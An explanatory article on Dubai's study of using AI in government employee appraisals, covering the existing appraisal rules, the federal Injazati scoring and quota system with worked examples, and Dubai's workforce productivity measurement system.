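# Dubai's study of AI for assessing government employees' performance

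## What has Dubai said about using AI to assess its employees?

The Dubai Government Human Resources Department (DGHR), which oversees personnel rules for the emirate's government bodies, is studying whether artificial intelligence could help with their employees' annual appraisals, which end in a rating. Abdullah Al Falasi, the department's director general, spoke about the study on 23 November 2026 at a human resources forum in Dubai. He hopes AI could give a more accurate account of what employees produce and achieve, and that employees might then disagree less with the line managers who set their targets and propose their ratings. Dubai has adopted nothing so far, and DGHR has published no design.

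### Dubai's government and its personnel department

Dubai is one of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each emirate has its own government, separate from the federal government, which runs the ministries. Civil servants in Dubai can therefore have different employers. An inspector at Dubai Customs works for the emirate, while an official in a federal ministry's Dubai office works for the federation.

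The UAE's federal government has its own personnel agency, the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), and its own Federal Human Resources Law. FAHR runs an AI agent that answers questions about personnel policy and handles routine requests for more than 50,000 federal employees, according to People Matters' *WEF recognises FAHR's HR AI agent as global best practice*. In May 2026, Virgin Radio Dubai reported that the UAE government was working towards moving half of all government operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks across several steps, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. That target is part of the context in which DGHR works, but it isn't evidence of what Dubai will do with its own appraisals.

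The Executive Council heads Dubai's government, runs the emirate's administration and issues resolutions that its government bodies follow. The appraisal rules are based on such resolutions, so a change that bound every body would probably need one too. DGHR works a level below the Council, on policies and programmes, and each body has its own human resources department for daily work. Dubai Media Office reported that Al Falasi chaired a meeting at which DGHR presented its current and proposed projects to personnel managers from several bodies. DGHR also trains those managers. According to Dubai Media Office, the first group in its programme for "chief talent officers" has 30 participants from 21 government bodies.

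### Productivity and performance

Al Falasi spoke of measuring productivity to improve performance appraisals, but productivity and performance are different. Productivity is output divided by the resources used to produce it, such as services delivered per hour worked. Performance is how well someone does the whole job, including the quality of their work, the difficulty of their cases and the help they give colleagues.

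In a hypothetical licensing office, one clerk closes 60 applications in a 40-hour week and another closes 40, so their productivity is 1.5 and 1.0 applications an hour. If colleagues have to reopen 15 of the first clerk's files, and the second clerk took the hard cases and trained a newcomer, a manager could reasonably rate the second clerk higher. The hourly figures would still be correct, but they would leave out most of what the manager considered. For a policy adviser or a lawyer, it is hard even to define a unit of output.

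Dubai also has a Workforce Productivity Measurement System, which compares government bodies and is separate from the appraisal of individuals. DGHR announced it in August 2026 under a 2025 Executive Council resolution, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Dubai Adopts a Unified Government System for Measuring Workforce Productivity* (2026). Ata, in *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities*, describes it as linking staffing and spending to the results of services. The system is easy to confuse with individual appraisal, and anyone who saw only the headline of The National's *Dubai government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (2026) could easily have concluded in August that Dubai was already scoring individual employees.

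### The statements of 23 November

Al Falasi said that the use of AI in the annual appraisal was still "under study", in reply to a question from the Arabic-language daily Emarat Al Youm on the sidelines of the forum (Khalil, 2026, *More Accurate Productivity and Fewer Disagreements with the Manager*). DGHR had been working for about two years on revising the performance management system, the rules for setting targets, reviewing progress, rating employees and rewarding them. The rapid advance of AI then led the department to start the study over.

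The restart suggests that DGHR sees AI as more than an extra feature for a nearly finished system, since it could have added a feature without starting over. It also means the project is at an early stage despite its age. Neither Khalil nor the other Arabic accounts record what the first two years produced or whether any of that work survives.

Al Bayan's *AI Assesses the Performance of Dubai Government Employees* (2026) gives the fullest account of the day. It reports that DGHR is looking at whether AI could measure employees' productivity and document their achievements more accurately, which "might" reduce disagreements between them and their direct superiors at appraisal time. Khalil's report includes the same hedge. Both reporters paraphrase nearly everything, so their exact words are weak evidence of DGHR's own wording. For example, Al Bayan says AI would "document" achievements, while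 Khalil says it would help to "prove" them.

Al Bayan's headline is much firmer than its article. The headline is in the present tense, as if AI were already rating people, but the article's first paragraph ends with Al Falasi's point that the use of these techniques is still under study. About an hour and a half later, the same reporter published an English version on the news site Emirates 24|7 with an accurate headline. *Dubai explores using AI to assess government employee performance* (Al-Washahi, 2026) describes DGHR as "exploring" the idea.

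Al Bayan reported that Al Falasi also called for governance of the use of AI in appraisals and employment decisions, and said that employees would still be able to file grievances, whether a decision came from an official or from AI. A grievance is an employee's formal request that a committee review a decision, such as a rating. Employees could file one within their government body or at the level of the central committees.

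That last phrase allows for a decision that comes from AI. Al Falasi may have meant only a decision in which AI had played some part, or he may have wanted to leave room for ratings that software produces and no manager changes. The first reading seems likelier given what he had said in June, but a newspaper's paraphrase is not enough to be sure.

Al Falasi was more definite about hiring. Trials already use AI to help compare job candidates, and he insisted that people must stay involved in the selection, now and in the future. He also mentioned a platform from the Emirati Human Resources Development Council in Dubai that analyses job seekers' CVs, helps to improve them and suggests suitable vacancies. His reported comments on human involvement concern the choice of candidates. Neither newspaper reports an equally clear commitment for appraisal, although the same principle might be expected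 to apply because a rating also affects a career.

The rest of his remarks were about employees as users of AI. DGHR wants them to learn and to try new tools within set limits, and he listed skills they would need, including curiosity, asking the right question and analysing data critically. In his view, the quality of the results depends on whether employees understand the problem and can examine what the tool produces. He was talking about employees using AI in their own work, but a line manager reading an AI summary of someone's year would need the same abilities.

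### The two forums of 2026

DGHR planned two linked forums for 2026. The first, "HR in the Agentic Age", took place in June with the slogan "Agents at Work. Humans in Charge. Policy as Guide." The Arabic slogan, as reported in Emarat Al Youm's *Human Resources Forum Discusses the Use of AI in Dubai's Government Work* (2026), is more specific about people's role, and its middle part puts humans in the decision-making position.

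In a press release carried by Zawya before the June forum, DGHR said participants would discuss which workforce decisions must remain under human authority. Al Falasi answered in general terms at the event, saying that AI can analyse information and make recommendations but "it cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions", according to a release Zawya published afterwards. DGHR has not yet publicly applied this statement to appraisal. If it did so strictly, AI could prepare material for a rating and even recommend one, but a person would have to decide the rating and answer for it.

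The department also presented a white paper in June on the governance of agentic AI in government personnel systems. Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making* calls it a reference framework covering transparency, accountability, institutional trust and responsible use. Officials can consult such a framework when they write rules, but it does not by itself give employees anything to rely on in a dispute. The forum also included a "policy lab", where participants offered recommendations for later policy.

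Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government agency, held a workshop with DGHR in October, between the forums. Personnel directors reviewed government bodies' existing uses of AI and chose priorities for new ones. The results were to feed into a roadmap still in preparation, according to Al Bayan's *Digital Dubai Looks Ahead to the Future of Government Human Resources* (2026). Iman bin Khatam, who heads policies and programmes at DGHR, said at the workshop that building AI into personnel processes would make decisions more accurate and practice more consistent between government bodies. She expected the main results to be presented at the next forum. The published account of the workshop does not mention appraisal, although people commonly want appraisals to be accurate and consistent.

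The second forum, on 23 November, had the slogan "AI: New Roles and Renewed Skills". Al Bayan's *Dubai Government Human Resources Forum Examines How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reported that DGHR expected 200 to 250 participants from government and private companies at the InterContinental hotel in Dubai Festival City. The programme's four themes were the quality of working life, trust and governance, professional growth, and keeping up with rapid change. About 40 senior personnel officials were also due to meet at a round table.

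The sessions on trust and governance come closest to addressing appraisal. Their topics included safeguards for fairness and transparency, protection of employees' data and rights, and human oversight of decisions that affect careers. These were topics for discussion, and the programme is not binding. Still, DGHR has now raised human oversight at both forums, so it would be awkward for the department to propose a system without it.

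### What is settled and what is still open

Dubai has decided only to study the use of AI in appraisals, and the existing appraisal rules stay in place in the meantime. Al Falasi's assurance about grievances is the firmest statement so far about any future system. It comes from the official in charge, but it was spoken, and DGHR has not yet made it a published rule for AI-assisted ratings.

The department is studying whether AI could measure productivity and document achievements within a revised performance management system. The expected benefits are greater accuracy and fewer disagreements. Neither newspaper reports Al Falasi citing a trial that supports these expectations or giving figures on how often employees and managers disagree today.

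The list of things that DGHR has not disclosed is longer:

- It has not named the data that AI would use. Records of completed tasks, employees' own descriptions of their work, managers' notes, attendance logs and emails are all conceivable, and they differ greatly in how much they reveal and how far they intrude.
- The type of AI is unknown. A language model, which reads and writes text, could summarise a year of reports, while a simpler statistical tool could count and compare cases.
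- So is the supplier. DGHR could build a system with Digital Dubai or buy one from a company.
- There is no timetable, either for the end of the study or for a trial.
- DGHR has not listed the bodies and occupations that a system would cover.
- Above all, it has not settled in public whether AI would advise the line manager or decide the rating.

The last of these matters most for employees. Using a tool to gather evidence for a manager to read and correct would be a modest change to the present arrangement, but letting it issue ratings would be a large one, even with the same data and model. Al Falasi's remarks so far could describe either use.

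DGHR appears to have said nothing more about it by early December. The next day's coverage of the forum turned to recruitment. Personnel officials interviewed for *Five Challenges in Choosing the Right Employee for Dubai's Government* (Ali, 2026) complained of a shortage of professional certificates and of candidates who expect higher salaries than their experience warrants. Khamis Al Muhairi, who runs human resources at Dubai Customs, proposed that DGHR, the government bodies and the Dubai Careers job platform use AI together to match applicants' skills to vacancies.

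## How are government employees appraised now?

While DGHR studies AI, Dubai's government bodies still appraise their staff under Executive Council Resolution No. 39 of 2018, in force since January 2019. News reports on the resolution describe its phases and managers' duties, but not how managers turn a year's work into a rating. The federal government publishes how ratings are calculated in its own system, Injazati ("my achievements"), including the arithmetic. Injazati does not cover Dubai government employees, but it is the best documented comparison, and its published rules show which parts of a rating are measured and which are not.

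### Dubai's system

Dubai introduced a unified appraisal system in June 2008. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, told all local government bodies to adopt it for employees in every grade, Emirates 24|7 reported. The system was meant to align each person's work with their organisation's plans and to tie progress and reward to merit. Ahmad bin Byat, the Council's secretary-general at the time, promised a fair and equal audit of employees' performance.

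Sheikh Hamdan issued Resolution No. 39 ten years later. Argaam's *Dubai's crown prince approves plan to improve government performance* (2018) gave its aims as higher productivity and competitiveness. In July that year, the ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, had called the results of a staff survey unacceptable because only 60% of employees at five government offices said they were satisfied at work. He had given managers six months to improve matters. The National's *Dubai Government workers to be given performance targets in new scheme* mentioned the survey when reporting the resolution, though the survey was about workplaces in general, not appraisal.

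The two fullest reports differ slightly on who the resolution covers. Gulf News says it applies to all Dubai government employees except temporary ones, while The National mentions full-time staff. It is unclear from the reports whether the resolution covers part-time employees, who have a separate category of appointment under Dubai's personnel law, Law No. 8 of 2018. That law covers civilian staff, both citizens and foreigners, and requires every government body to use the appraisal system that the Council's chairman approves. Chief executives have had their own system since 2021, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves the performance management system for Dubai Government CEOs*.

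An appraisal has five phases, according to Gulf News: performance planning, periodic review, evaluation, "budgeting and adjustment of scores", and rewards and recognition. Planning links each employee's targets to the government body's strategic targets. The manager then checks progress during the year and evaluates the result.

Dubai's fourth phase is most likely calibration, the review and adjustment of managers' ratings so that they are comparable across an organisation. Its English name refers to a budget, probably because the Arabic word *muwazana* can mean either "budget" or "balancing". Law No. 8 uses the word in the first sense in its article on workforce budgets. But in the Arabic edition of the federal Injazati guide, the matching phase is *al-dabt wal-muwazana*, or "adjustment and balancing", which the English versions call calibration or moderation. In one place, FAHR's English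 booklet, *Injazati System* (2025), still has the more literal "Committee for Control and Balancing" right beside "Calibration Committee".

Calibration addresses differences in how strictly managers rate their staff. A strict manager and a generous one can give different year-end ratings to two employees who did equally good work, and a third person then has to compare them. In Dubai, the director general of each government body sets up a review committee, which examines the evaluations of the body's units and discusses them with managers. Neither newspaper explains whether the committee can change an individual's rating, but the phrase "adjustment of scores" suggests that somebody can.

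The line manager must also discuss the result with the employee, objectively and transparently. It is unclear whether this discussion comes before or after the adjustment. If it comes before, the employee may later receive a different rating, and if it comes after, the manager may have to defend a rating that someone else chose. An employee who disputes the result can ask for a review.

Employees who miss more than six months for a valid reason, including national service, receive a "satisfactory" rating for that year. Law No. 8 uses the ratings "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations" as conditions for various benefits, and "satisfactory" may be a newspaper's translation of "meets expectations". The news reports give few other details of the rating scale. They neither list all its levels nor mention a quota limiting the share of employees who may receive a given rating. The resolution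 makes DGHR responsible for proposing amendments, which would include the revision the department has now restarted, but the reports mention no later amendment.

### What a rating is worth in Dubai

By law, an employee needs a rating of at least "meets expectations" in the last appraisal to get any promotion. That rating is enough for an ordinary "financial promotion", a pay rise without a change of grade or duties, if a year has passed since the last one. For an exceptional financial promotion, the employee needs "exceeds expectations", and two years must have passed since the previous exceptional one.

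UAE citizens also need a rating of "exceeds expectations" in their latest appraisal for their employer to send them on a study mission. The same condition applies to study leave, although a director general can waive it for part-time study of an important or rare subject. Seniority counts towards promotion only when appraisal results are equal. The law describes promotion as a tool for career development, not an entitlement.

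Each body also runs its own incentive awards, in which a cash award can't exceed one month's basic salary. Separate bonuses cover the whole government. Sheikh Hamdan approved 152 million dirhams in bonuses for civilian employees in December 2023, under DGHR's criteria, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves AED152 million in performance-based bonuses to civilian employees*. He approved 277 million in March 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves AED277 million in performance-based bonuses for civilian employees*.

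Most employees have little reason to argue about small differences within a level, but they have more reason to argue about the boundary between "meets" and "exceeds", because an exceptional pay rise or a period of study can depend on it.

### Injazati's yearly cycle

The UAE Cabinet adopted Injazati in November 2025 and put it into force on 1 January 2026, in place of a system from 2020. It applies to employees of federal bodies under the federal personnel law, except support staff in grades 8 to 14, whose managers assess them on their assigned duties. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025* (2025) divides the work into four stages:

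- From January to March, the employee and the line manager agree on targets and on the behaviour that the job requires.
- From February to October, they meet to review progress and keep a record of what they discussed.
- In November and December, the employee and the manager complete the annual evaluation and talk it through.
- From January to March of the following year, senior officials calibrate the ratings, employees can file grievances, and the body distributes rewards.

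Federal managers are now carrying out the first year-end evaluations under Injazati, and federal bodies have until March 2027 to finish calibrating them. Nobody can yet judge from the results whether its ratings are fair.

Injazati's rules on absence also differ from Dubai's. A federal employee who works less than six months of the year for an acceptable reason gets no rating and no periodic pay increment. Someone on national service can be rated, but no higher than "meets expectations". An employee in either position could do better or worse under the other government's rules, so Injazati's details are not a reliable guide to Dubai's resolution.

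### From targets to a score

Each employee has three to five targets, each with two to five measurable indicators. FAHR's *Performance Management System "Injazati" Procedures Guide for Federal Government Employees* (2025) describes how the targets are weighted and scored. Each target carries 10% to 40% of the weight, and the weights add up to 100%. At the end of the year, the employee enters the results with supporting evidence. Software divides each result by the planned figure, averages these ratios within each target, multiplies each average by the target's weight and adds up the products.

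The guide gives the example of a head of employee relations with three targets. One of them, improving the work environment, has a weight of 30% and two indicators. Employee satisfaction was supposed to rise by 5% and rose by 8%, which counts as 160%. Employees' requests were supposed to take no more than three working days and took three, which counts as 100%. The average is 130%, and 30% of that is 39 points. The other two targets add about 42 and 30 points, for a total of roughly 112%.

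Behaviour makes up the rest of the score. The line manager grades the employee on six capabilities, such as customer focus and collaboration. "Proficient" counts as 100%, "partially proficient" as 85% and "not proficient" as 65%. The head of employee relations averages 93%. At this level of seniority, targets count for 70% and behaviour for 30%, so the overall score is 0.7 × 112% + 0.3 × 93%, or 106.3%, which is rated "exceeds expectations".

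This person's higher rating depends on a single indicator. If satisfaction had risen by exactly the planned 5%, the overall score would have been just under 100% and the rating "meets expectations". Setting the goal at 8% from the start would have had the same effect, even with the same work and survey results. Better measurement would not settle whether 5% was a reasonable goal, and in the worked example a result far above an easy goal counts in full.

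The weights given to targets and behaviour vary with the job. The split is 80/20 for leaders; 70/30 for supervisors, experts, specialists and employees in grades 1 to 3; and 60/40 for technical and administrative staff in grades 4 to 7. FAHR's English booklet gives 70/20 for the middle group, evidently a misprint because it adds up to only 90%. The UAE Cabinet's *Annexes to Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025* (2025), the Arabic original of the annexes and the guide's example all use 70/30.

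Behaviour scores are capped at 100% but target scores are not, so the weights also make the top level harder for junior staff to reach. It requires an overall score above 125%. With perfect marks for behaviour, a leader needs more than 131% on targets, an employee in the middle group about 136%, and a technical or administrative employee about 142%.

People supply many of the numbers used in the appraisal. The manager and the employee choose the targets, weights and planned figures, and the manager's judgement of behaviour accounts for up to 40% of the result. An AI tool that collected evidence would help most with the reported results, perhaps somewhat with examples of behaviour, and less with the choices made in January.

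### What each level brings

The annexes set five performance levels, the share of a body's employees who may receive each one, and the possible rewards. They state bonuses as a number of gross salaries, presumably monthly ones.

| Level | Overall score | Share of employees | Annual bonus, up to | Ordinary pay rise, up to | Promotion in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, exceptional | Over 125% | 0–5% | 2 gross salaries | 10% of basic salary | One grade, exceptionally two |
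| 4, exceeds expectations | 101–125% | 0–15% | 1.5 gross salaries | 7% of basic salary | One grade |
| 3, meets expectations | 81–100% | 60–80% | 1 gross salary | 5% of basic salary | None |
| 2, below expectations | 65–80% | 0–15% | None | None | None |
| 1, unacceptable | Under 65% | 0–5% | None | None | None |

Employees at level 4 can also receive an exceptional pay rise of up to 15% of basic salary, and those at level 5 up to 20%. FAHR's guide lists the 15% rise for level 3 as well, but the annexes, which are part of the Cabinet's resolution, rule it out. Employees rated level 5 two years in a row can be considered for a fast track that can move them up three grades. All these rewards depend on the government body's budget, and no rating entitles an employee to them.

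An employee rated Level 2 gets no bonus or promotion but keeps the periodic increment. An employee rated Level 1 loses the increment too and faces a procedure, set out in FAHR's booklet, that can end in dismissal. The human resources department gives the employee a written warning and three months to improve, and prepares an improvement plan with the line manager. If the work doesn't improve, the employee gets a second warning and a final three months. After that, the body may dismiss the employee for incompetence, and the employee can challenge the decision.

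### Calibration and the limits on high ratings

The line manager's rating is only a proposal, so a score of 106.3% does not guarantee "exceeds expectations". The rating goes through two to four levels of review, typically from a section head or department director to an assistant undersecretary and then the undersecretary. Finally, a calibration committee of senior officials considers the ratings and can change any that do not fit the evidence of what the employee achieved.

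Committee members may never have worked with the employee, so they depend on the file, and a manager who writes badly or keeps few notes can put a strong employee at a disadvantage. DGHR is studying the use of AI to document achievements more fully, among other uses, which would give the committee more information.

The committee also has to keep the body within its quotas, which is unrelated to the quality of the evidence. One argument for quotas is that rewards come out of a limited budget, so without them a manager who rated everyone as exceptional would take money from teams with stricter managers. But a quota fixes the number of high ratings regardless of how many people have earned one.

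In a federal body with 200 employees, 70 might exceed their targets by enough to score 101% or more overall. The normal quotas allow 10 people at level 5 and 30 at level 4, so the other 30 high scorers are rated "meets expectations" (level 3). The head of the body may raise each quota by up to five percentage points for work reasons. Even at that maximum, which allows 20 people at level 5 and 40 at level 4, 10 people whose scores would justify a higher rating are left at level 3. Someone who drops from level 4 to level 3 because of the quotas can lose up to half a gross salary in bonus and the chance of promotion to the next grade that year.

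More accurate measurement could change who gets the 40 or 60 ratings, but it can't increase the number available. It might show that fewer than 70 people had earned one, for instance because some managers had accepted weak evidence, and that would ease the pressure. If all 70 did exceed their targets, an accurate record would give those who missed out a stronger complaint than before, because nobody could dispute what they had achieved. Their complaint wouldn't be with their line manager, who may well have proposed the higher rating and, under Injazati's timetable, has already discussed the evaluation with them before calibration starts.

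The quotas can also cause problems in the middle of the scale. No more than 80% of employees may receive "meets expectations" (level 3), which is 160 people in a body of 200. Suppose that only 20 exceed their targets and the other 180 do what their managers expected. Twenty of those 180 can't be rated at level 3, so the committee has to give them either a higher rating than their scores justify or a lower one even though they did nothing wrong.

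How far this applies to Dubai depends on what its review committees do in the fourth phase. If they only even out differences between strict and generous managers, better evidence could settle many of the disagreements Al Falasi has in mind. If they also limit each rating to a fixed share of employees, some employees would still lose a rating they had earned, even if AI recorded their work well.

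## What does Dubai's workforce productivity system measure?

Dubai already uses AI to help measure the productivity of government bodies and their services, but not of individual employees. Its Workforce Productivity Measurement System compares the services a body delivers with the staff, salaries and working hours it uses to deliver them. The results can guide decisions about staffing and budgets, but they can't show which employees deserve an "exceeds expectations" rating. No published description connects them to the annual appraisal.

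### From a pilot to 32 government bodies

DGHR began piloting the system in a few government bodies in 2020. In 2023 a steering committee took over developing the method and preparing more bodies to use it. A year later the system was still officially a project. DGHR told personnel managers that it would supply productivity indicators for bodies that provide key services, according to Dubai Media Office's *DGHR reviews capacity of key projects to improve workforce efficiency in Dubai*.

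Sheikh Hamdan gave the system a legal basis in September 2025 with Executive Council Resolution No. 67 of 2025. The resolution overrides conflicting provisions in other resolutions and lets DGHR decide the order in which government bodies join. The steering committee disbanded once its work was done.

DGHR announced on 23 August 2026 that the system now covered 32 bodies. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai adopts unified Government Workforce Productivity Measurement System* says that the system draws on millions of data points and that its tools use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data, but doesn't specify which patterns. Calculating a productivity ratio takes only division, so the machine learning presumably does something else, such as forecasting demand for a service or flagging odd results.

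The system covers more people than the appraisal rules do. According to Khaleej Times' *Dubai to implement government workforce productivity system in phases* (2025), it includes all employees of the government bodies and staff of private companies that provide services on a body's behalf. Whether or not Dubai had this in mind, counting contractors prevents a body from appearing more productive simply because it handed its service counters to a company and removed those hours from its own total.

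### Inputs, phases and duties

The resolution sets out a cycle that begins with government bodies comparing the services they delivered with their workforce size, total salaries, actual working hours and "other relevant data". The next steps are to analyse the results, develop initiatives to improve efficiency and services, and finally evaluate the system itself. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues resolution on Workforce Productivity Measurement System* says that a procedural guide will detail each phase. DGHR does not appear to have published that guide, the list of indicators or any results, and the August announcement doesn't say which phase the 32 bodies have reached.

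Several organisations share the work:

- The General Secretariat of the Executive Council, the Council's administrative office, identifies and classifies government services. It approves the list of services, the data on them and their performance indicators.
- DGHR runs the system. It writes the procedural guide, develops and validates the productivity indicators, reviews the results, recommends improvements and checks that bodies comply. It reports to the General Secretariat.
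- Dubai Digital Authority, the formal name of Digital Dubai, advises on the digital platform, the tools for analysis and the links between databases.
- The Department of Finance helps DGHR to verify budgets.
- Each government body lists its services, supplies data on them and on its workforce and budget, and acts on recommendations about financial efficiency.

The General Secretariat's decisions about what counts as a separate service can change the results. If it lists permit renewals separately rather than as part of the original permit, an office with many renewals shows more output for the same work. It makes sense for an organisation outside the body being assessed to decide this, since each body supplies much of the data used to judge it.

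The Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, part of Digital Dubai, appears to have a larger role than the summary of the resolution suggests. Its chief executive, Younus Al Nasser, spoke at a seminar on government productivity in October 2026. Al Bayan reported that the establishment helps design and review the method, develops and approves indicators, and makes sure that data from different bodies are comparable.

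### Two permit offices

Two hypothetical permit offices show how much the result depends on the method. Office A handles only simple permits and Office B only complex ones. With 36,000 staff hours each, Office A issues 12,000 permits a year and Office B issues 9,000, so on a plain count Office A is a third more productive.

That comparison treats a permit for a shop sign and a permit for a tower block as the same amount of work. If one complex permit counts as 1.5 simple ones, Office B has produced 13,500 units, 12.5% more than Office A. Office B is ahead whenever a complex permit counts as more than 1.33 simple ones.

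The choice of 1.5 therefore needs a justification from outside the two offices. Office A spends three hours on each permit and Office B spends four. Setting the weight by those times gives 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, which makes the two offices exactly equal. This method would make them equal whatever their times were, because it assumes that each office takes as long as its permits require. A better weight could, for example, come from a group of offices whose staff handle both kinds of permit. If simple permits take them three hours on average and complex ones four and a half, 1.5 is reasonable.

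The resolution also lists three measures of the resources used, which can give different results. Suppose Office A has 20 employees, while Office B has 24 who work shorter hours but are paid more per hour because complex permits require engineers.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 12,000 simple | 9,000 complex |
| Output in units, with a complex permit counted as 1.5 | 12,000 | 13,500 |
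| Staff hours | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| **Units per hour** | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Employees | 20 | 24 |
| **Units per employee** | 600 | 563 |
| Total salaries, in dirhams | 3.6 million | 4.32 million |
| **Salary cost per unit, in dirhams** | 300 | 320 |

Office B is now more productive per hour but less productive per employee and per dirham of salary. Someone planning shifts would care most about hours, while the Department of Finance would probably look at salaries. A single productivity score for each office would have to combine these measures, and DGHR has not disclosed whether its system produces one.

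None of these ratios measures how well an individual employee worked. Office B's average of 563 units could come from 24 people who each do about that much, or from a few very fast engineers and several colleagues who struggle. It could also owe more to good software than to anyone's effort. An appraisal that gave every employee the office's average would reward the weakest for the work of the strongest, which largely defeats its purpose.

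### Why government output is hard to measure

A bakery can use prices to add up its output of bread and cakes. If a cake costs five times as much as a loaf, it counts for five times as much output, because customers were willing to pay that price. Most government services have no market price. Some are free, and the government sets permit fees itself, so a fee is weak evidence of what the permit is worth.

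Statisticians long avoided the problem by valuing government output at what it cost to produce. A ministry that spent 100 million dirhams was counted as producing 100 million dirhams' worth of services, so its measured productivity could never change, however well or badly it worked. Britain began counting services instead in 1998, and the economist Tony Atkinson then led an independent review of the methods. The *Atkinson Review* (2005) became a standard reference.

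The Atkinson Review recommended adjusting government output for quality, based on how much the service itself contributes to the result people care about. Measuring that contribution is the harder part. Fire deaths may fall because the fire service has improved, but also because more homes have smoke alarms, and the fire service should get credit only for its own share. Atkinson also warned against reducing productivity to one number and recommended checking it against independent evidence.

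Britain's Office for National Statistics still works broadly this way. It counts the activities in a service and weights them by their average cost, much as a complex permit in the permit example is weighted by the time it takes. For some services it then adjusts for quality, using measures such as survival rates and waiting times in healthcare. It divides the resulting output by a measure of inputs that includes staff, purchased goods and services, and the use of buildings and equipment. For defence, where output can't sensibly be counted, it continues to assume that output equals input.

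The British figures mainly track how productivity changes over time within a service, rather than ranking hospitals against schools, which would be close to meaningless. At the seminar, Al Nasser similarly described Dubai's approach as tracking changes in inputs and outputs for services and government bodies. That is easier to defend than a league table, because nobody can say how many ambulance journeys equal one building permit. A service can still be compared with its own past results, for example by showing that it did 5% more this year with the same hours, provided that its mix of cases stayed about the same.

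The mix often does change, and automation is one reason. If software approves the simple permits, employees are left with the difficult ones and may finish fewer an hour, even though the office as a whole is issuing more. Dubai will have to deal with this because Al Falasi said at the seminar that he wants to measure how much AI applications improve productivity. A measure based only on staff hours would also overstate the software's benefit, because it would leave out what the software cost. The system collects budget data, but DGHR hasn't explained whether that data includes spending on software.

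Even a careful count of work done can be misleading when the best improvement is to stop doing some of it. Saleh Al Hammouri of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government argued in Al Bayan in November 2026 that abolishing a useless procedure can be more productive than automating it. He pointed out that a government body may process thousands of transactions efficiently while people still have to submit the same documents repeatedly.

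To illustrate his point, suppose that 4,000 of Office A's 12,000 permits are renewals that serve no purpose, and the office abolishes them. Renewals take less time than other permits, so staff hours fall by only a quarter, from 36,000 to 27,000, while output falls by a third. The public files 4,000 fewer applications and the government saves 9,000 hours, but measured productivity drops from 0.33 to 0.30 permits an hour. A manager judged on this indicator would have a reason to keep the renewals.

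Dubai's officials are aware of the general problem. Al Falasi said that measurement should cover the quality and effect of services as well as their volume, and Al Nasser wanted it to include their economic and social effects. But these are aims for the system's development. The published accounts don't explain whether or how quality enters the calculation today, or how much weight it gets, so an outsider can't tell whether the system would rank Office A or Office B higher, or whether it would penalise Office A for abolishing the renewals.

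### How much the system holds about individuals

The system's name can be confusing, more so in Arabic than in English. Al Bayan's report on the seminar calls it a system for measuring the productivity of "employees" in one place and of "human resources" in another. The text of The National's August article is also ambiguous. It first refers to keeping track of employee productivity, then says the system monitors the efficiency of 32 departments.

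Al Nasser's description is the best evidence on this point, because it comes from one of the people responsible for the method and specifies that productivity is measured at the level of services and government bodies. The stated aims also fit this description, because efficient services and sustainable use of resources can be judged from totals. So can the cost-effectiveness of personnel budgets, an aim that Dubai Media Incorporated's *Workforce Productivity Measurement System* adds.

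It is unknown whether the system receives only totals. To calculate Office A's productivity, DGHR needs the figure of 36,000 hours but not the names of the people who worked them. A body could supply that figure as a single number, or it could supply attendance and payroll records for each employee, which the platform would then add up. The published ratio would be the same, but the individual records would leave DGHR with a database from which somebody could later try to calculate individual scores. The resolution does provide for links between databases.

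The reference to "millions of data points" doesn't establish whether the system holds records about individual employees. If 32 bodies each reported ten figures a month on each of 100 services, they would produce 384,000 figures a year, or nearly two million in five years, none of them about a named person.

Al Falasi said that the system helps to match employees' skills to the requirements of their jobs, which is a stronger hint that the data may go into more detail. That could mean comparing whole occupations, for instance finding that a department has too many clerks and too few data analysts, or comparing named employees with the posts they hold. Even comparing named employees with their posts would not be an appraisal, since a person can have the right skills for a job and still do it badly.

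The system can affect employees even without individual scores. DGHR may recommend that an office with low productivity reorganise its work, and Al Falasi spoke of directing staff towards areas of higher value and priority. A good employee might have to move because their office is overstaffed, while a weaker one in a busy office stays. The system could also influence appraisals, because existing rules link each employee's targets to those of the government body. If a body adopts a productivity target, a manager could assign part of it to the team, although no source reports that this has happened.

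Passing a target down in this way would need care. Al Hammouri observed that an outstanding employee may achieve little in a complicated procedure but could achieve much more in a well-organised one. He concluded that governments should focus less on the employee's productivity and more on that of the whole system. That is sensible advice for people who design services, but it doesn't help a line manager who has to rate the employee in December and would need to know what that person did and how much of the delay others caused.

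The system is better suited to questions about groups. Participants at the October seminar wanted to use its results to measure how government initiatives affect employees' wellbeing and efficiency. If a department tried shorter working hours, for example, the system could show whether output per hour rose enough to make up for the lost time. Differences between employees would matter much less in that comparison, because it would cover the same people before and after the change.

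## How could AI measure an employee's work and document achievements?

DGHR has published no design for AI in appraisals, so outsiders can only look at what is technically possible and what other employers have tried. In principle, software could collect work records, identify what each employee did, compare it with their targets, adjust for difficult cases, draft a summary and propose a score. The best-known recent uses in office work are much narrower. JPMorgan lets managers draft reviews with a chatbot, and the UAE's federal government offers employees AI for writing their targets. The United States collected weekly lists of accomplishments from federal employees but stopped after about six months.

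### From records to a proposed score

A specialist in a government body might have three targets for the year: moving paper procedures online, answering other departments' requests on time, and updating the body's manuals. A case system records who handled and closed each request, and when. Shared documents carry their authors' names and a history of edits. A calendar might show that the specialist attended 40 meetings about a project, but not whether they contributed anything. Comments from customers and colleagues can cover quality, which the other sources mostly miss. Emails and chat messages would supply much of the missing information, but they would also let the employer read far more than it needs for an appraisal.

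Injazati uses the simpler method of asking the employee, whose year-end form also has room for comments and attachments, according to FAHR's user guide. AI could fill in a similar form month by month for the employee to correct. Few people can remember in December everything they did in March, so even this modest help could be useful.

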